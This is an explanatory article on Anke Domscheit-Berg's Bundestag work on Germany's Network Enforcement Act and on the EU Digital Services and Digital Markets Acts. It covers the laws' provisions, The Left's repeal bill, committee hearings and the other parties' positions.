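# Anke Domscheit-Berg on Big Tech market power, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

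## Who is Anke Domscheit-Berg, and what do the laws in question do?

Anke Domscheit-Berg is a German politician and writer who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from October 2017 to March 2025 for The Left, a socialist party in opposition throughout those years. She worked on digital policy there. She was in office for nearly all the time that Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), a 2017 law on how large social networks must handle complaints about illegal posts, was in effect. She was also in office while the EU developed two regulations that it adopted in 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal content, user complaints and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for how the largest digital companies must behave, to keep markets open.

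### Career

Domscheit-Berg worked in the technology business before trying to regulate it. After earning a business degree, she spent years as a consultant at Accenture and McKinsey, then worked as a lobbyist for Microsoft in Germany from 2008 to 2011. The agency London Speaker Bureau gives her full title at Microsoft as Director Government Relations and Innovative Government Programs Lead. After leaving Microsoft, she founded two consultancies, one of which advised politicians and public authorities on opening up their work to citizens.

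Domscheit-Berg belonged to the Greens before moving in 2012 to the Pirate Party, a small party built around internet freedoms. She chaired its Brandenburg state branch for about a year and left the party in 2014. She won a seat in the Bundestag in 2017 on The Left's Brandenburg list, but joined that party only in 2021.

Domscheit-Berg was The Left's lead member on the Bundestag's digital committee from 2017 to 2021, according to the committee's account of its own work, *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (Bundestag, 2021). In November 2023 the Bundestag (2023) still listed her as one of the party's two full members there. She was also a deputy member of the inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, a body of members of parliament and outside experts. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists her as chair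 of the project group on AI and the state. Other people represented The Left in the commission's separate group on AI and the media, which dealt with social networks.

Domscheit-Berg did not stand in the 2025 election. When the computer magazine c't asked why, in an interview that appeared in English as heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, she said that "no one should serve more than two terms" because long service cuts members off from ordinary life. She planned to write and give talks on digital policy, and perhaps do some consulting, but named no new public office.

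### The Network Enforcement Act

The NetzDG entered into force on 1 October 2017, a few weeks before Domscheit-Berg took the seat, and networks had until January 2018 to set up their procedures. The introduction at the Bundestag's hearing on the bill described it as a response to a long rise in insults, threats and incitement online. The law set deadlines for companies to act on speech offences already in the Criminal Code and created no new ones.

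It covered commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, but not messaging services or sites with their own editorial content. According to ITIF's *Germany’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), a briefing by an American technology think tank, the law applied to 22 categories of offence, including defamation, public insult and incitement to violence. It did not cover posts that were merely false or unpleasant.

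The law centred on two deadlines. Section 3 of the *Network Enforcement Act* (2017) required a network to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, unless it had agreed a longer period with the police or prosecutors, and all other unlawful content generally within seven days. A network could take longer than a week if a post's legality depended on facts it still had to establish. Short summaries of the law often present the seven days as a fixed limit, but The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank on freedom of expression, points out that the final text was looser than the draft.

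Other duties surrounded the deadlines:

- Networks had to offer a complaints procedure that users could easily find. Facebook built one alongside its ordinary reporting button and, as The Future of Free Speech recounts, paid a fine because it was too well hidden.
- They had to tell the complainant what they had decided, and to name an agent in Germany who could receive legal papers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises.
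- Any network with more than 100 complaints in a year had to publish a report in German every six months, with figures on complaints, removals and the time that each decision took.

The maximum fine was 5 million euros for a responsible individual. Authorities could multiply it by ten for a company, hence the often-quoted 50 million, as ARTICLE 19 (2017), a London organisation that defends free expression, explained when the law passed. Only a systematic failure to remove illegal posts could bring a fine, not a single wrong decision. ARTICLE 19 still expected serious harm to free speech, because a network risked a fine if it kept leaving illegal posts up but not if it kept deleting lawful ones. It is hard to tell from the wording alone how much the looser deadlines weakened this incentive to delete.

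The DSA took over the earlier law's subject in February 2024, and Germany's Digital Services Law (DDG) repealed most of what remained that May. In 2025, ITIF still described the earlier law as if it were fully in force.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA builds on an older principle that a company storing other people's content is not liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal. It must then remove the content or block access. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, noted in *Digital Services Act* (2022), while the regulation was still a draft, that German law already worked in much the same way and had additional, stricter rules for social networks. The DSA adds detailed rules on how a company comes to know of illegal content and what it then owes to everyone involved.

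Lawyers call this part "notice and action". Under Article 16, every hosting service, whatever its size, must let anyone report content electronically. A proper notice gives the exact web address, explains why the content is illegal and, in most cases, includes the sender's name and e-mail address. If a careful company could see from the notice, without detailed legal study, that the content is illegal, the company is treated as knowing about it and loses its protection from liability unless it acts quickly. The company must decide in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, but there is no 24-hour or seven-day limit. If it removes or restricts a post, it must give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. On all but the smallest platforms, both that person and the person who reported the post have six months to contest the decision free of charge.

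A second tier of duties applies to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the risks from their design, including their recommendation algorithms, and take measures against those risks. Article 34 requires them to consider the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public security, gender-based violence, and harm to health or to minors. Much of this concerns lawful content. The NetzDG had nothing comparable, because every duty in it began with a complaint about a particular post.

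Outsiders need data to check such an assessment, so Article 40 lets researchers who study these risks apply for access to a very large platform's internal data. A national authority vets the applicants, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The conditions are lighter for data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts.

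Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 6 billion euros for a company with a turnover of 100 billion. This maximum is higher than the NetzDG's 50 million euros for any company with a turnover above about 833 million. The European Commission enforces the duties that apply only to very large platforms, and national authorities share the rest of the enforcement.

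### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA regulates economic power, not the content of posts. Under ordinary competition law, an authority acts after the fact and has to define a market, prove dominance and then prove abuse, which can take a decade. For a handful of companies, the DMA replaces that process with a fixed list of things they must and must not do. The Commission calls these companies gatekeepers because other businesses depend on them to reach customers.

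Designation runs mostly on numbers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It had a turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same core service in at least three member states.
- That service, for instance a search engine, an app store, a social network or a messenger, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
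- It reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that crosses the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, but it may argue that it is still not a gatekeeper. The Commission may also designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. In September 2023 it designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, where Domscheit-Berg used to work, as gatekeepers. It added Booking in 2024.

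Some of the duties protect rival businesses. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of competitors, and it must let traders tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Other duties protect users more directly. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its different services without consent, and it must let users take their data with them, free of charge and in real time. Article 7 also requires interoperability, which lets users of one service communicate with users of another, but only for messengers. It does not cover social networks, and the regulation only required the Commission to consider later whether to include them.

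The DMA allows higher fines than the DSA, up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover and up to 20 percent for a repeated offence. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can also impose structural remedies, such as requiring it to sell part of its business.

### One post under three laws

Suppose a user of a large social network falsely writes that the owner of a bicycle shop in Potsdam was convicted of fraud. The network has 50 million monthly users in the EU, including several million in Germany, and belongs to a gatekeeper that also runs a messaging service.

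Under the NetzDG, the shop owner would have filed a complaint through the network's form. The network would have had to review it at once and check the post against Germany's defamation offences. It could hardly have called the post manifestly unlawful, because no one could tell from the wording whether a court had ever convicted the owner. The seven-day limit would therefore have applied instead of the 24-hour one, with extra time if the network wanted to hear from the person who posted it. If the network found the claim false and defamatory, it would have had to delete or block the post, keep a copy for ten weeks as evidence, and tell both sides what it had decided and why. If it had wrongly left the post up, the owner could have gone to a civil court, but the Federal Office of Justice could have fined the network only if such failures formed a pattern.

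Under the DSA, the owner sends the network a notice with the web address and an explanation. A notice that only says "this is a lie" may not give the network knowledge of anything illegal, but one with a clean certificate from the criminal records office attached probably does. German law determines whether the post is defamatory, because the DSA does not define defamation. The network confirms receipt, decides whether to remove the post and informs the owner, though there is no fixed deadline for the decision. If it removes the post, it also gives the author its reasons. Whoever loses can complain to the network, then turn to a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or go to court. The network must also examine in its yearly risk assessment whether its algorithms push defamatory posts to large audiences.

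The owner gains a better-documented procedure and a way to appeal, but the law no longer requires networks to act within a set number of days. Whether the owner is better off depends on how quickly networks act without that deadline.

The DMA does not apply to the post. None of its duties depends on whether a statement is true or lawful, and the Commission could not use it to have any statement removed. It becomes relevant if the owner wants to leave the network. The gatekeeper must then hand over the owner's data in a usable form and may not make cancelling needlessly difficult. If the owner switches to another messenger whose provider has requested a connection, messages to friends on the gatekeeper's messenger should still get through. But customers who follow the shop on the network will not see what it posts elsewhere, so the owner can leave only by giving up that audience. A company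 whose users cannot easily leave has less reason to treat their complaints well, so market power also affects how disputes over content are handled.

### What an opposition member could do

Domscheit-Berg had no vote on either EU regulation. The Commission proposed both in December 2020, and the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, then negotiated the final texts. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Commission had proposed a turnover threshold of 6.5 billion euros for gatekeepers, and the European Parliament wanted 8 billion. The final threshold is 7.5 billion. The Bundestag could only adopt a position for the German government to take into account in the Council, which required a majority that The Left never had.

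The NetzDG was different in principle, because the Bundestag could amend it at any time. The Left introduced its own bill on the NetzDG, as any parliamentary group may, but the governing parties can vote such bills down. The Left held two of the 21 seats on the digital committee from 2017 to 2021.

That left speeches, motions, questions to the government and committee work. The committee questioned representatives of Google, Facebook and Twitter, and on 3 March 2021 it discussed the drafts of the DSA and the DMA in public with Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner. Three weeks later it held a hearing on digital violence against women, with a motion from The Left on the agenda. The Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021) lists Domscheit-Berg first on that motion. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023)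 records another motion from The Left, by Petra Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and others, on the proposed EU regulation of artificial intelligence. Most of the committee's work is harder to follow, since 74 of its 85 meetings in the first term were closed to the public.

Questions to the government could bring out facts it had not volunteered. In the interview with heise online, Domscheit-Berg said the coalition had promised to commission open-source software as a rule, but its answers showed that it did so in 0.5 percent of cases. She also described inviting experts from civil society groups to hearings, and credited years of questioning with better reporting on the sustainability of federal IT. Of legislation, she said, "I can't say that I got law xy passed."

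## Why did Domscheit-Berg want to change the NetzDG?

The Left agreed that criminal posts were a serious problem but objected to making companies decide which posts were criminal, under a deadline and the threat of a fine. On 11 December 2017, three weeks before the law took full effect, its parliamentary group introduced a bill to repeal part of it. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Teilaufhebung des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2017) lists Petra Sitte first among the sponsors and Domscheit-Berg second. It presents the group's reasoning and doesn't show which parts Domscheit-Berg wrote. Her questions at a hearing in June 2020 are in her own words, but they deal with narrower matters.

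### What the bill would have struck out and kept

The main target was section 3 of the NetzDG. The sponsors kept its first paragraph, under which networks had to offer an easily found way to complain and an effective, transparent procedure for handling complaints. They struck nearly all the detailed requirements for that procedure, including the 24-hour and seven-day deadlines. Most of the other changes followed from this:

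- **Fines:** The authorities could still have fined a network for having no complaints procedure, no accessible reporting channel, no proper report or no agent in Germany. They could no longer have fined it for running its procedure badly.
- **Court review:** Under the NetzDG, the authority needed a court's ruling that a post was unlawful before it could fine a network for leaving the post up. The bill abolished that kind of fine, so the sponsors dropped the ruling too.
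- **Reports:** Networks would have gone on publishing their half-yearly figures. The sponsors wanted better information for the later debate.
- **User data:** The NetzDG had widened the grounds for obtaining a user's details from a platform. The sponsors wanted to reverse this to protect anonymous and pseudonymous use of the internet, and argued that prosecutors would lose nothing.

The sponsors did not discuss the drawbacks of the cuts. The cuts would also have removed the duty to explain each decision to both sides, which helped people whose posts a network had wrongly removed. Slow or careless networks would have faced little risk of action by the authorities.

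The sponsors presented the bill as a stopgap. They preferred a new approach that would include better prosecution and media education, but thought it impossible to work one out with civil society groups by 1 January 2018. Full repeal would have removed rules that almost everyone found useful. For later, they suggested that a network could mark a post as disputed during a legal review, and the users affected could then ask a court to decide whether it was unlawful. They did not explain how the courts would handle the number of cases.

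### The over-removal argument

Critics of the NetzDG feared what they called overblocking, the removal of lawful posts along with criminal ones. In the Bundestag text, the sponsors argue that networks must make legal decisions that are sometimes very hard, and that only same-day deletion guarantees that they will escape a penalty. They conclude that networks will delete lawful posts to be safe.

The conclusion also depends on networks risking no comparable penalty for deleting lawful posts. The sponsors did not spell this out, but ARTICLE 19 had made the point when the law passed. Suppose a moderator sees a one in five chance that a court would call a certain post incitement. Only keeping the post could contribute to a fine, so the cautious choice is to delete it. A network that always does this will remove four lawful posts of this kind for every criminal one.

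The claim about same-day deletion is the weakest step in the sponsors' argument. The 24-hour limit did not cover doubtful posts, and networks could not be fined for a single mistake. The argument works only if networks could not reliably tell doubtful posts from manifestly unlawful ones, or did not want to spend money on checking.

The sponsors also called the NetzDG a privatisation of law enforcement. They held that courts should decide what is criminal and that the state should prosecute it. This objection would apply even if moderators deleted no lawful posts.

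### How well the argument stood up

On 15 May 2019, the Legal Affairs Committee heard ten experts on The Left's bill and a competing bill from the far-right AfD to repeal the whole law. Domscheit-Berg attended as a guest from outside the committee. The law had been in full effect for 16 months, so the experts could compare the prediction with experience. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 52. Sitzung* (2019) contains little evidence that networks were deleting lawful posts on a large scale, but also little data that could have shown whether they were.

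Sonja Boddin of ichbinhier, a Hamburg association, spoke from the point of view of people targeted by hate speech. She welcomed the law and did not share most of the objections to it. She argued that networks had always had to delete unlawful posts they knew about, and that prosecution was still up to prosecutors and courts. Her group had seen some unjustified blocks in early 2018 but no general over-removal. It also saw fewer manifestly unlawful posts, though the tone of the comment sections it watched had not noticeably improved. These are impressions rather than counts, and outsiders can notice remaining posts more easily than deleted ones. Boddin also wanted networks to hear the users concerned, and favoured a way to settle disputes out of court.

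The firmest numbers came from Sabine Frank, Google's head of regulation in Germany, who told the committee that YouTube had received about 465,000 complaints under the NetzDG in 2018. YouTube found a breach of its own rules or of German criminal law in 25.25 percent of them, or roughly 117,000, and removed 94 percent of these within 24 hours. It left about three quarters of the reported content up, so it did not simply delete everything reported to it. But many of the rejected complaints may have had no merit, and the figures do not show how many of the 117,000 removed posts were lawful.

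It is also unclear how many of these removals were due to the NetzDG. Frank first said that YouTube had removed most of the posts under its own community guidelines, but later put the guidelines' share at 25 percent. At the next hearing, in June 2020, the media law professor Marc Liesching put it at about 80 percent, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 98. Sitzung* (2020). Liesching compared the guidelines to a lawnmower that networks drive over all complaints before checking them against criminal law. He thought some lawful posts probably disappeared this way, but said that nobody outside the companies could know. If he was right about the share, The Left's bill would have left most removals untouched, because it did not restrict what companies could delete under their own rules. The bill could have helped only where the deadlines had pushed companies to apply their own rules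 more freely.

Two lawyers at the 2019 hearing disputed that the law gave networks an incentive to delete posts carelessly. Martin Eifert, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that the law required an effective procedure and that, interpreted in line with the constitution, this included properly assessing each post. Under this interpretation, an authority could also fine a network for careless deletion. Michael Elsner, a senior prosecutor who spoke for the German Association of Judges, said that Google, Facebook and Twitter could afford qualified staff, and that illegal posts spread too fast for longer deadlines. Elsner's point shows that networks could judge posts carefully, but not that they had a financial reason to do so. The fines Eifert described would give them one, but no one at the hearing named a network that had paid such a fine.

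Other experts in the Bundestag transcript described the imbalance from the user's side. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, said a network could delete a post within a day, while its author had to sue to get it back. Joachim Steinhöfel, a lawyer who had brought such cases, said losing one cost about 4,000 euros in the first instance and 9,000 euros after an appeal. Matthias Kettemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research saw a structural imbalance at the expense of free expression. He also called it problematic to leave enforcement to private companies, in reply to a question Niema Movassat asked for The Left. But he said that there were not enough data to tell whether the law was achieving its aim, and that the networks' reports did not yet contain enough information to answer the important questions.

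Heinz-Josef Friehe, the president of the Federal Office of Justice, was more confident at the 2020 hearing. He said his office had never observed overblocking, and that the networks seemed unafraid of it and hired good lawyers. His account counts against the idea that fear of fines drove their decisions. In 2019 the office had mentioned only one case of suspected systematic failure to delete, and was still collecting examples. But its task under the law was to find posts that networks had wrongly left up, so it was not well placed to notice lawful posts they had removed.

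There was stronger evidence for the sponsors' other premise, that the state hardly prosecuted such posts. Elsner told the committee that when prosecutors asked networks for a suspect's details, the networks usually referred them to the American authorities, who would not help with acts that are legal in the United States, such as displaying a swastika. In 2020 Josephine Ballon of HateAid, which advises victims of online abuse, said that insults were practically never prosecuted. But because victims could not rely on prosecutors, she wanted stronger rights for them to obtain user data and sue, whereas the sponsors of The Left's bill had wanted to remove the rights that the NetzDG had added.

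### Domscheit-Berg's questions in 2020

On 17 June 2020, the committee held a hearing on a government bill to amend the NetzDG. The bill would let users contest a network's decision to delete a post or leave it up, make complaints easier to file and allow the Federal Office of Justice to supervise networks without opening a case for a fine. A separate bill against right-wing extremism and hate crime would require networks to report certain criminal posts, with user data, to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The Bundestag passed this second bill the same week, but the Federal President delayed signing it because of constitutional doubts about access to user data, so it did not become law until spring 2021. The amendment on users' rights became law later that year.

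Domscheit-Berg asked two questions of Anne Busch-Heizmann of Digitale Gesellschaft, a digital rights group that had opposed the NetzDG since 2017. According to the Bundestag transcript, she first asked about the government's decision to amend the law again before its evaluation was finished. Busch-Heizmann replied that some early findings had apparently gone into the bill, but that an unfinished evaluation could contribute little, and that its data and methods needed scientific scrutiny.

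The second question was about researchers' access to the networks' data. Domscheit-Berg pointed out that the bill did not require networks to grant access, only to report whether they had, and asked if that was enough. Busch-Heizmann did not answer yes or no, but said that researchers must be able to study platforms independently and that the law must regulate their access clearly. Simon Hegelich, a political data scientist in Munich, had already given the committee a reason to doubt voluntary access. He had led a project under Social Science One, a scheme for sharing Facebook data with researchers, and said that Facebook never delivered the data it had promised and that what did arrive was almost useless.

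Later Domscheit-Berg asked Liesching how to reconcile the new reporting duty with the new right to contest a deletion. Under one bill, a network had to tell users about its decision at once, but under the other it was supposed to wait four weeks after informing the police. Liesching added that when a network deletes a post as incitement and reports it, the network usually never hears what the prosecutors decided. If the author contests the deletion, the network will leave the post down, because it may commit an offence itself by restoring a post for which a court later convicts the author. Liesching had no solution and only advised the government to amend a law with one bill at a time.

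Domscheit-Berg's question shows that she saw a practical flaw in the reporting duty. She asked only how to avoid the conflict, so her question leaves open whether she opposed the duty in principle.

The new right to contest decisions partly corrected the imbalance behind the over-removal argument. Ballon doubted that it would help much, because the government had set no deadline for deciding these challenges and she expected networks to deal first with the deletions for which they could be fined. Liesching added that the procedure did not cover posts removed under a network's own rules, which by his figures accounted for four out of five removals.

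### How the other parties differed

All four opposition parties criticised the NetzDG, but they wanted different things. The AfD considered it an attack on free speech, and its 2017 Bundestag bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*, would have repealed it completely. By January 2020 the AfD had added an amendment to keep the duty to name an agent in Germany, but not the complaints procedure or the reports. In 2020 the liberal FDP proposed repealing the law and moving parts of it into the general law on online services. The Greens wanted to keep the law and add stricter reporting rules, as well as fines for networks that failed to restore wrongly deleted posts.

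The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), defended the law. They had justified it in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017) by pointing to an aggressive and often hateful tone online. At the 2019 hearing, Johannes Fechner of the SPD said the experts had hardly criticised it, which he credited to parliament's changes to the first draft.

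Some of The Left's reasons did overlap with the AfD's. Both parties warned of precautionary deletion and private law enforcement, and both wanted to reverse the wider access to user data. In a motion of May 2020, printed by the Bundestag (2020), the AfD also objected to amending the law before its evaluation, as Domscheit-Berg did a month later. So did Google. The parties' votes in the Legal Affairs Committee on 29 January 2020 separate them more clearly. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2020) gives them as follows:

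| Proposal | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD: repeal the whole law | AfD | CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP, The Left, Greens | none |
| FDP: civil liberties bill covering data retention and the NetzDG | FDP | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, The Left, Greens | none |
| The Left: repeal part of the law | The Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | Greens |
| Greens: keep and extend the law | The Left, Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | none |

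The Left voted against full repeal and for a motion that would have given networks new duties, backed by fines. In the digital committee, where Domscheit-Berg was the Left's lead member, the parties took the same positions on the AfD, Left and Green proposals that day. The committee's votes are recorded by party, not by name.

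## What did Domscheit-Berg welcome in the Digital Services Act, and what did they criticise?

Domscheit-Berg supported the DSA but criticised how Germany prepared to enforce it. On 21 March 2024 the Bundestag debated and passed the Digital Services Law (DDG), which names the German authorities responsible for the regulation and sets the fines; The Left abstained. According to the Bundestag's summary of the debate (2024), she said that hatred, incitement and death threats were part of everyday life online, that it was high time to act against digital violence, and that the DSA was an important tool for doing so. She complained of delay, missing staff and too little money for research.

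### What was left for Germany to decide

The DSA applied in full from 17 February 2024 without any German law, so the Bundestag could no longer change what platforms had to do, but it could decide who would supervise them. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated the electricity and gas networks. A new unit there, the Digital Services Coordinator, would oversee services based in Germany, take complaints from users and represent Germany on the European board of coordinators. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) would receive platforms' reports of serious crimes, and other bodies would handle youth and data protection.

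The Commission kept oversight of the very large platforms. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said the German law was about smaller services, of which there were more than 5,000 in the country. His FDP colleague Maximilian Mordhorst gave the examples of the question-and-answer site gutefrage.net and the recipe site chefkoch.de.

The DDG also ended most of the NetzDG, but kept the duty of networks based outside the EU to name an agent in Germany. The governing parties (SPD, Greens and FDP) added a resolution asking the government to move this duty into a planned law against digital violence, and to examine whether it could also cover companies based elsewhere in the EU. The resolution also dealt with the rule that website operators must publish a postal address. Journalists and people at risk of attack had complained that this forced them to reveal where they lived. The Left voted for the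 resolution.

### Domscheit-Berg's questions at the hearing

On 21 February, a month before the vote, the digital committee heard nine experts on the bill. Domscheit-Berg questioned Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how algorithms affect society. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024) shows her raising three problems, two of which she had hardly any time to discuss in the later plenary debate.

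She began with small non-profit services such as Mastodon, a social network made up of many separate servers, often run by volunteers. She said it was not easy to tell which duties such a service had to fulfil, and asked how the Federal Network Agency should help. Spielkamp suggested advice and written guides that volunteers could follow without legal risk, but said the agency would need staff for this. Groups like his had long called for alternatives to the big commercial platforms, and the rules for those platforms could now make the alternatives harder to run.

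Domscheit-Berg next asked how sending user data to the police might endanger people's control over their own information. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, had estimated that it would need about 450 staff positions to deal with platforms' reports, which she called extremely high compared with the roughly 70 for the Federal Network Agency. Spielkamp thought the BKA's forecast of 720,000 cases a year was massively exaggerated, because the number platforms had passed on so far was in the low hundreds. He wanted the law to say exactly which data a provider must hand over, so that companies would not send as much as possible to make the BKA's work easier.

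Svea Windwehr of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a group that goes to court over civil rights, had already warned of huge new police databases on potentially innocent users. She noted that the DSA's reporting duty covered every hosting service, not only social networks, and was triggered by a threat to a person's life or "safety", a word with no clear limits. The committee later conceded that the article was very vague and that the EU should make it more precise. It also required the government to report annually from 30 June 2025 on the number and type of crimes platforms had reported to the BKA.

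The bill gave the coordinator 300,000 euros a year for research, and in the second round Domscheit-Berg asked why more money mattered in the very first year. Spielkamp answered that before the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria in autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch had asked Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, about candidates and polls and found 30 percent of the answers wrong or misleading. Two days before the hearing, he had asked Google's Gemini about corruption allegations against a member of the Bundestag, and it had produced a detailed account of police searches, custody and a resignation. He wanted to run a similar study before the European elections that June.

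Spielkamp also said that an earlier AlgorithmWatch study of how Instagram ranked posts had cost about 80,000 euros, and that a publicly funded project on YouTube and TikTok, with several partners, had cost about 1.2 million. The coordinator's whole research budget of 300,000 euros would have paid for three studies like the first, or a quarter of the second project. These are one organisation's costs, and AlgorithmWatch stood to benefit from a larger budget. Even so, it is hard to see how the budget could cover several large platforms in a year with a European election and several state elections.

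### Why The Left abstained

The committee finished its work on the bill on 20 March. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024), gives The Left's reasons under the party's name. Domscheit-Berg was by then the party's only full member on the committee. The reasons match what she told the plenary the next day, but the wording is the committee's.

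The Left blamed the staff shortage on the delay. When the coalition negotiated the 2024 budget, no law had yet given the Federal Network Agency its new task, so the agency received 15 posts instead of the 75 it needed. The party expected the agency to be fully operational only in 2025. It also argued that, with so many elections that year, researchers needed to study networks of automated accounts, for instance on X, and the damage that disinformation does to democracy.

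The Left did credit the coalition with improvements. The committee had accepted several changes that experts asked for at the hearing:

- **Complaints to the coordinator:** The agency had to set up a complaints system that people could easily find and use. Lina Ehrig of the consumer association vzbv had criticised the bill for not requiring one.
- **Fines:** Under the government's draft, a platform that mishandled users' notices risked a fine only if it did so "persistently". Ehrig and Klaus Müller, the president of the Federal Network Agency, warned that this would leave the rule without effect, and the committee deleted the word.
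- **Advisory board:** A board of experts from research, civil society and business gained a right to information from the authorities, and the coordinator had to publish its recommendations.

The party voted for these amendments but considered them insufficient. In the plenary, Domscheit-Berg raised another objection, about the blocking of whole websites over copyright violations (*Stenografischer Bericht, 160. Sitzung*, Bundestag, 2024). Coalition politicians had told the media that such blocks would now require an order from a court or an authority. Domscheit-Berg said this was not so, and that The Left would continue to criticise it. She called the bill "unfortunately not yet good enough" for a yes vote.

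The text supports her on this point. The committee had added a sentence that keeps in place duties to remove or block content under court or official orders. This still allows such orders but does not require one for every block. The committee explained that it copied the sentence from the previous law to keep the legal position the same.

SPD, Greens and FDP passed the bill against the votes of CDU/CSU and AfD. The Left and one CDU/CSU member abstained in the final vote. The Left's abstention did not change the result, but it allowed the party to back the regulation without approving how the coalition had equipped it.

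### The CDU/CSU and the missing staff

The CDU/CSU also praised the DSA and attacked its implementation, but drew the opposite conclusion and voted no. Speaking for the party, Reinhard Brandl called the 2017 NetzDG a blueprint for the European regulation and said Germany had fallen from pioneer to straggler. He pointed out that this was the first digital law Wissing had presented in 834 days in office. Like Domscheit-Berg, Brandl objected that 15 people at the Federal Network Agency could not make the internet safe.

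Most of the figures cited concerned the police. According to the explanatory notes to the bill, the BKA would handle 720,000 cases a year, up from 6,000, and need 450 posts, up from 44. In reply to a question from the CDU/CSU, the government said it had provided none of these posts for 2024. It also could not say how much work would fall on prosecutors in the federal states.

On these numbers, even the full 450 posts would not have been enough. Each post would have had to handle about 1,600 cases a year, compared with about 136 before. This conclusion depends on the forecast, which Mordhorst disputed during the debate. Spielkamp's count of earlier reports was in the low hundreds, far below even Brandl's starting figure of 6,000, though the two men were probably counting different things.

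Brandl and Domscheit-Berg both complained about staffing, but they disagreed over where new staff should go. Brandl wanted the state to be able to follow up every report of a crime. Domscheit-Berg's questions suggest that she wanted a stronger regulator and was wary of sending much more data to the police. This position is awkward for her because The Left called for better prosecution in 2017, and that requires investigators, though not necessarily automatic reports from platforms.

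### The AfD's charge of censorship

Beatrix von Storch of the AfD told the plenary that the DDG brought internet censorship across the EU and opened the way to a digital police state. She argued that platforms would delete posts to avoid heavy fines, which the coordinator could impose without a court. She also attacked the unit's powers to search business premises without a judge's order and to appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms must prioritise. She called the unit a Green censorship authority because Klaus Müller had once been a Green minister in Schleswig-Holstein.

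Much of this does not fit the text. National law still determines which posts are illegal, and authors can contest deletions. The duty to report crimes to the police covers threats to life or safety, so it would not apply to von Storch's example of a user who complains about the government's heating policy.

She made a better argument at the February hearing, where she pointed out that the risk assessments of very large platforms depend on vague terms such as harm to public debate. Ralf Müller-Terpitz, a law professor in Mannheim, replied that the regulation requires platforms and authorities to respect fundamental rights at several points, and that supervisors could protect free expression when applying it, though this does not guarantee that they always will.

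In October 2024 the AfD went further, calling for the abolition of the DSA in a Bundestag motion. Until then, it wanted Germany to appoint no trusted flaggers and platforms to lose their protection from liability if they removed posts on their own initiative in a way that interfered with constitutionally protected speech.

### The Bundesrat's warning

The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal state governments, feared that the new rules would achieve too little. In its opinion on the bill, as summarised by the Bundestag, it described two regulatory steps backwards. The DSA contained no clear duty, backed by a penalty, to remove reported illegal posts by a deadline. It also required platforms to report only crimes that threatened someone's life or safety, whereas the NetzDG had included offences against public order.

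The government replied that EU law left no room for additional national rules on these matters. Tobias Schmid, director of North Rhine-Westphalia's media authority, agreed with the Bundesrat that the end of the NetzDG left a gap. He thought the states could close it themselves by amending their joint media treaty to let their media authorities act on the offences concerned.

The Bundesrat called the reporting duty too narrow and Windwehr called it too wide. Both were right, because it covers fewer kinds of crime than before but many more services. A cloud storage company that had no duties under the NetzDG must now report a suspected plan to kill someone, while a large social network no longer has to report a banned symbol that endangers nobody.

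### Does this fit the earlier criticism of the NetzDG?

The DSA sets no fixed deadlines for removing content. The Bundesrat regretted this change, but it removed The Left's main objection to the NetzDG. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, told the committee that she welcomed the end of fixed deadlines because platforms need time to judge insults and defamation correctly. The DSA also covers users' challenges to deletions and researchers' access to data, both of which Domscheit-Berg had asked about in 2020.

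Her unease about the BKA is also consistent with the earlier position. The 2017 bill was meant to reverse wider access to users' details, and in 2024 she again asked about the risks of handing over such data.

The DSA fits less well with the party's earlier objection to privatised law enforcement, because a company still makes the first decision on a post. This point does not appear in the Bundestag's summary of Domscheit-Berg's speech. Her objection to website blocks without an order from a court or authority rests on a similar idea, that private companies should not decide such questions alone.

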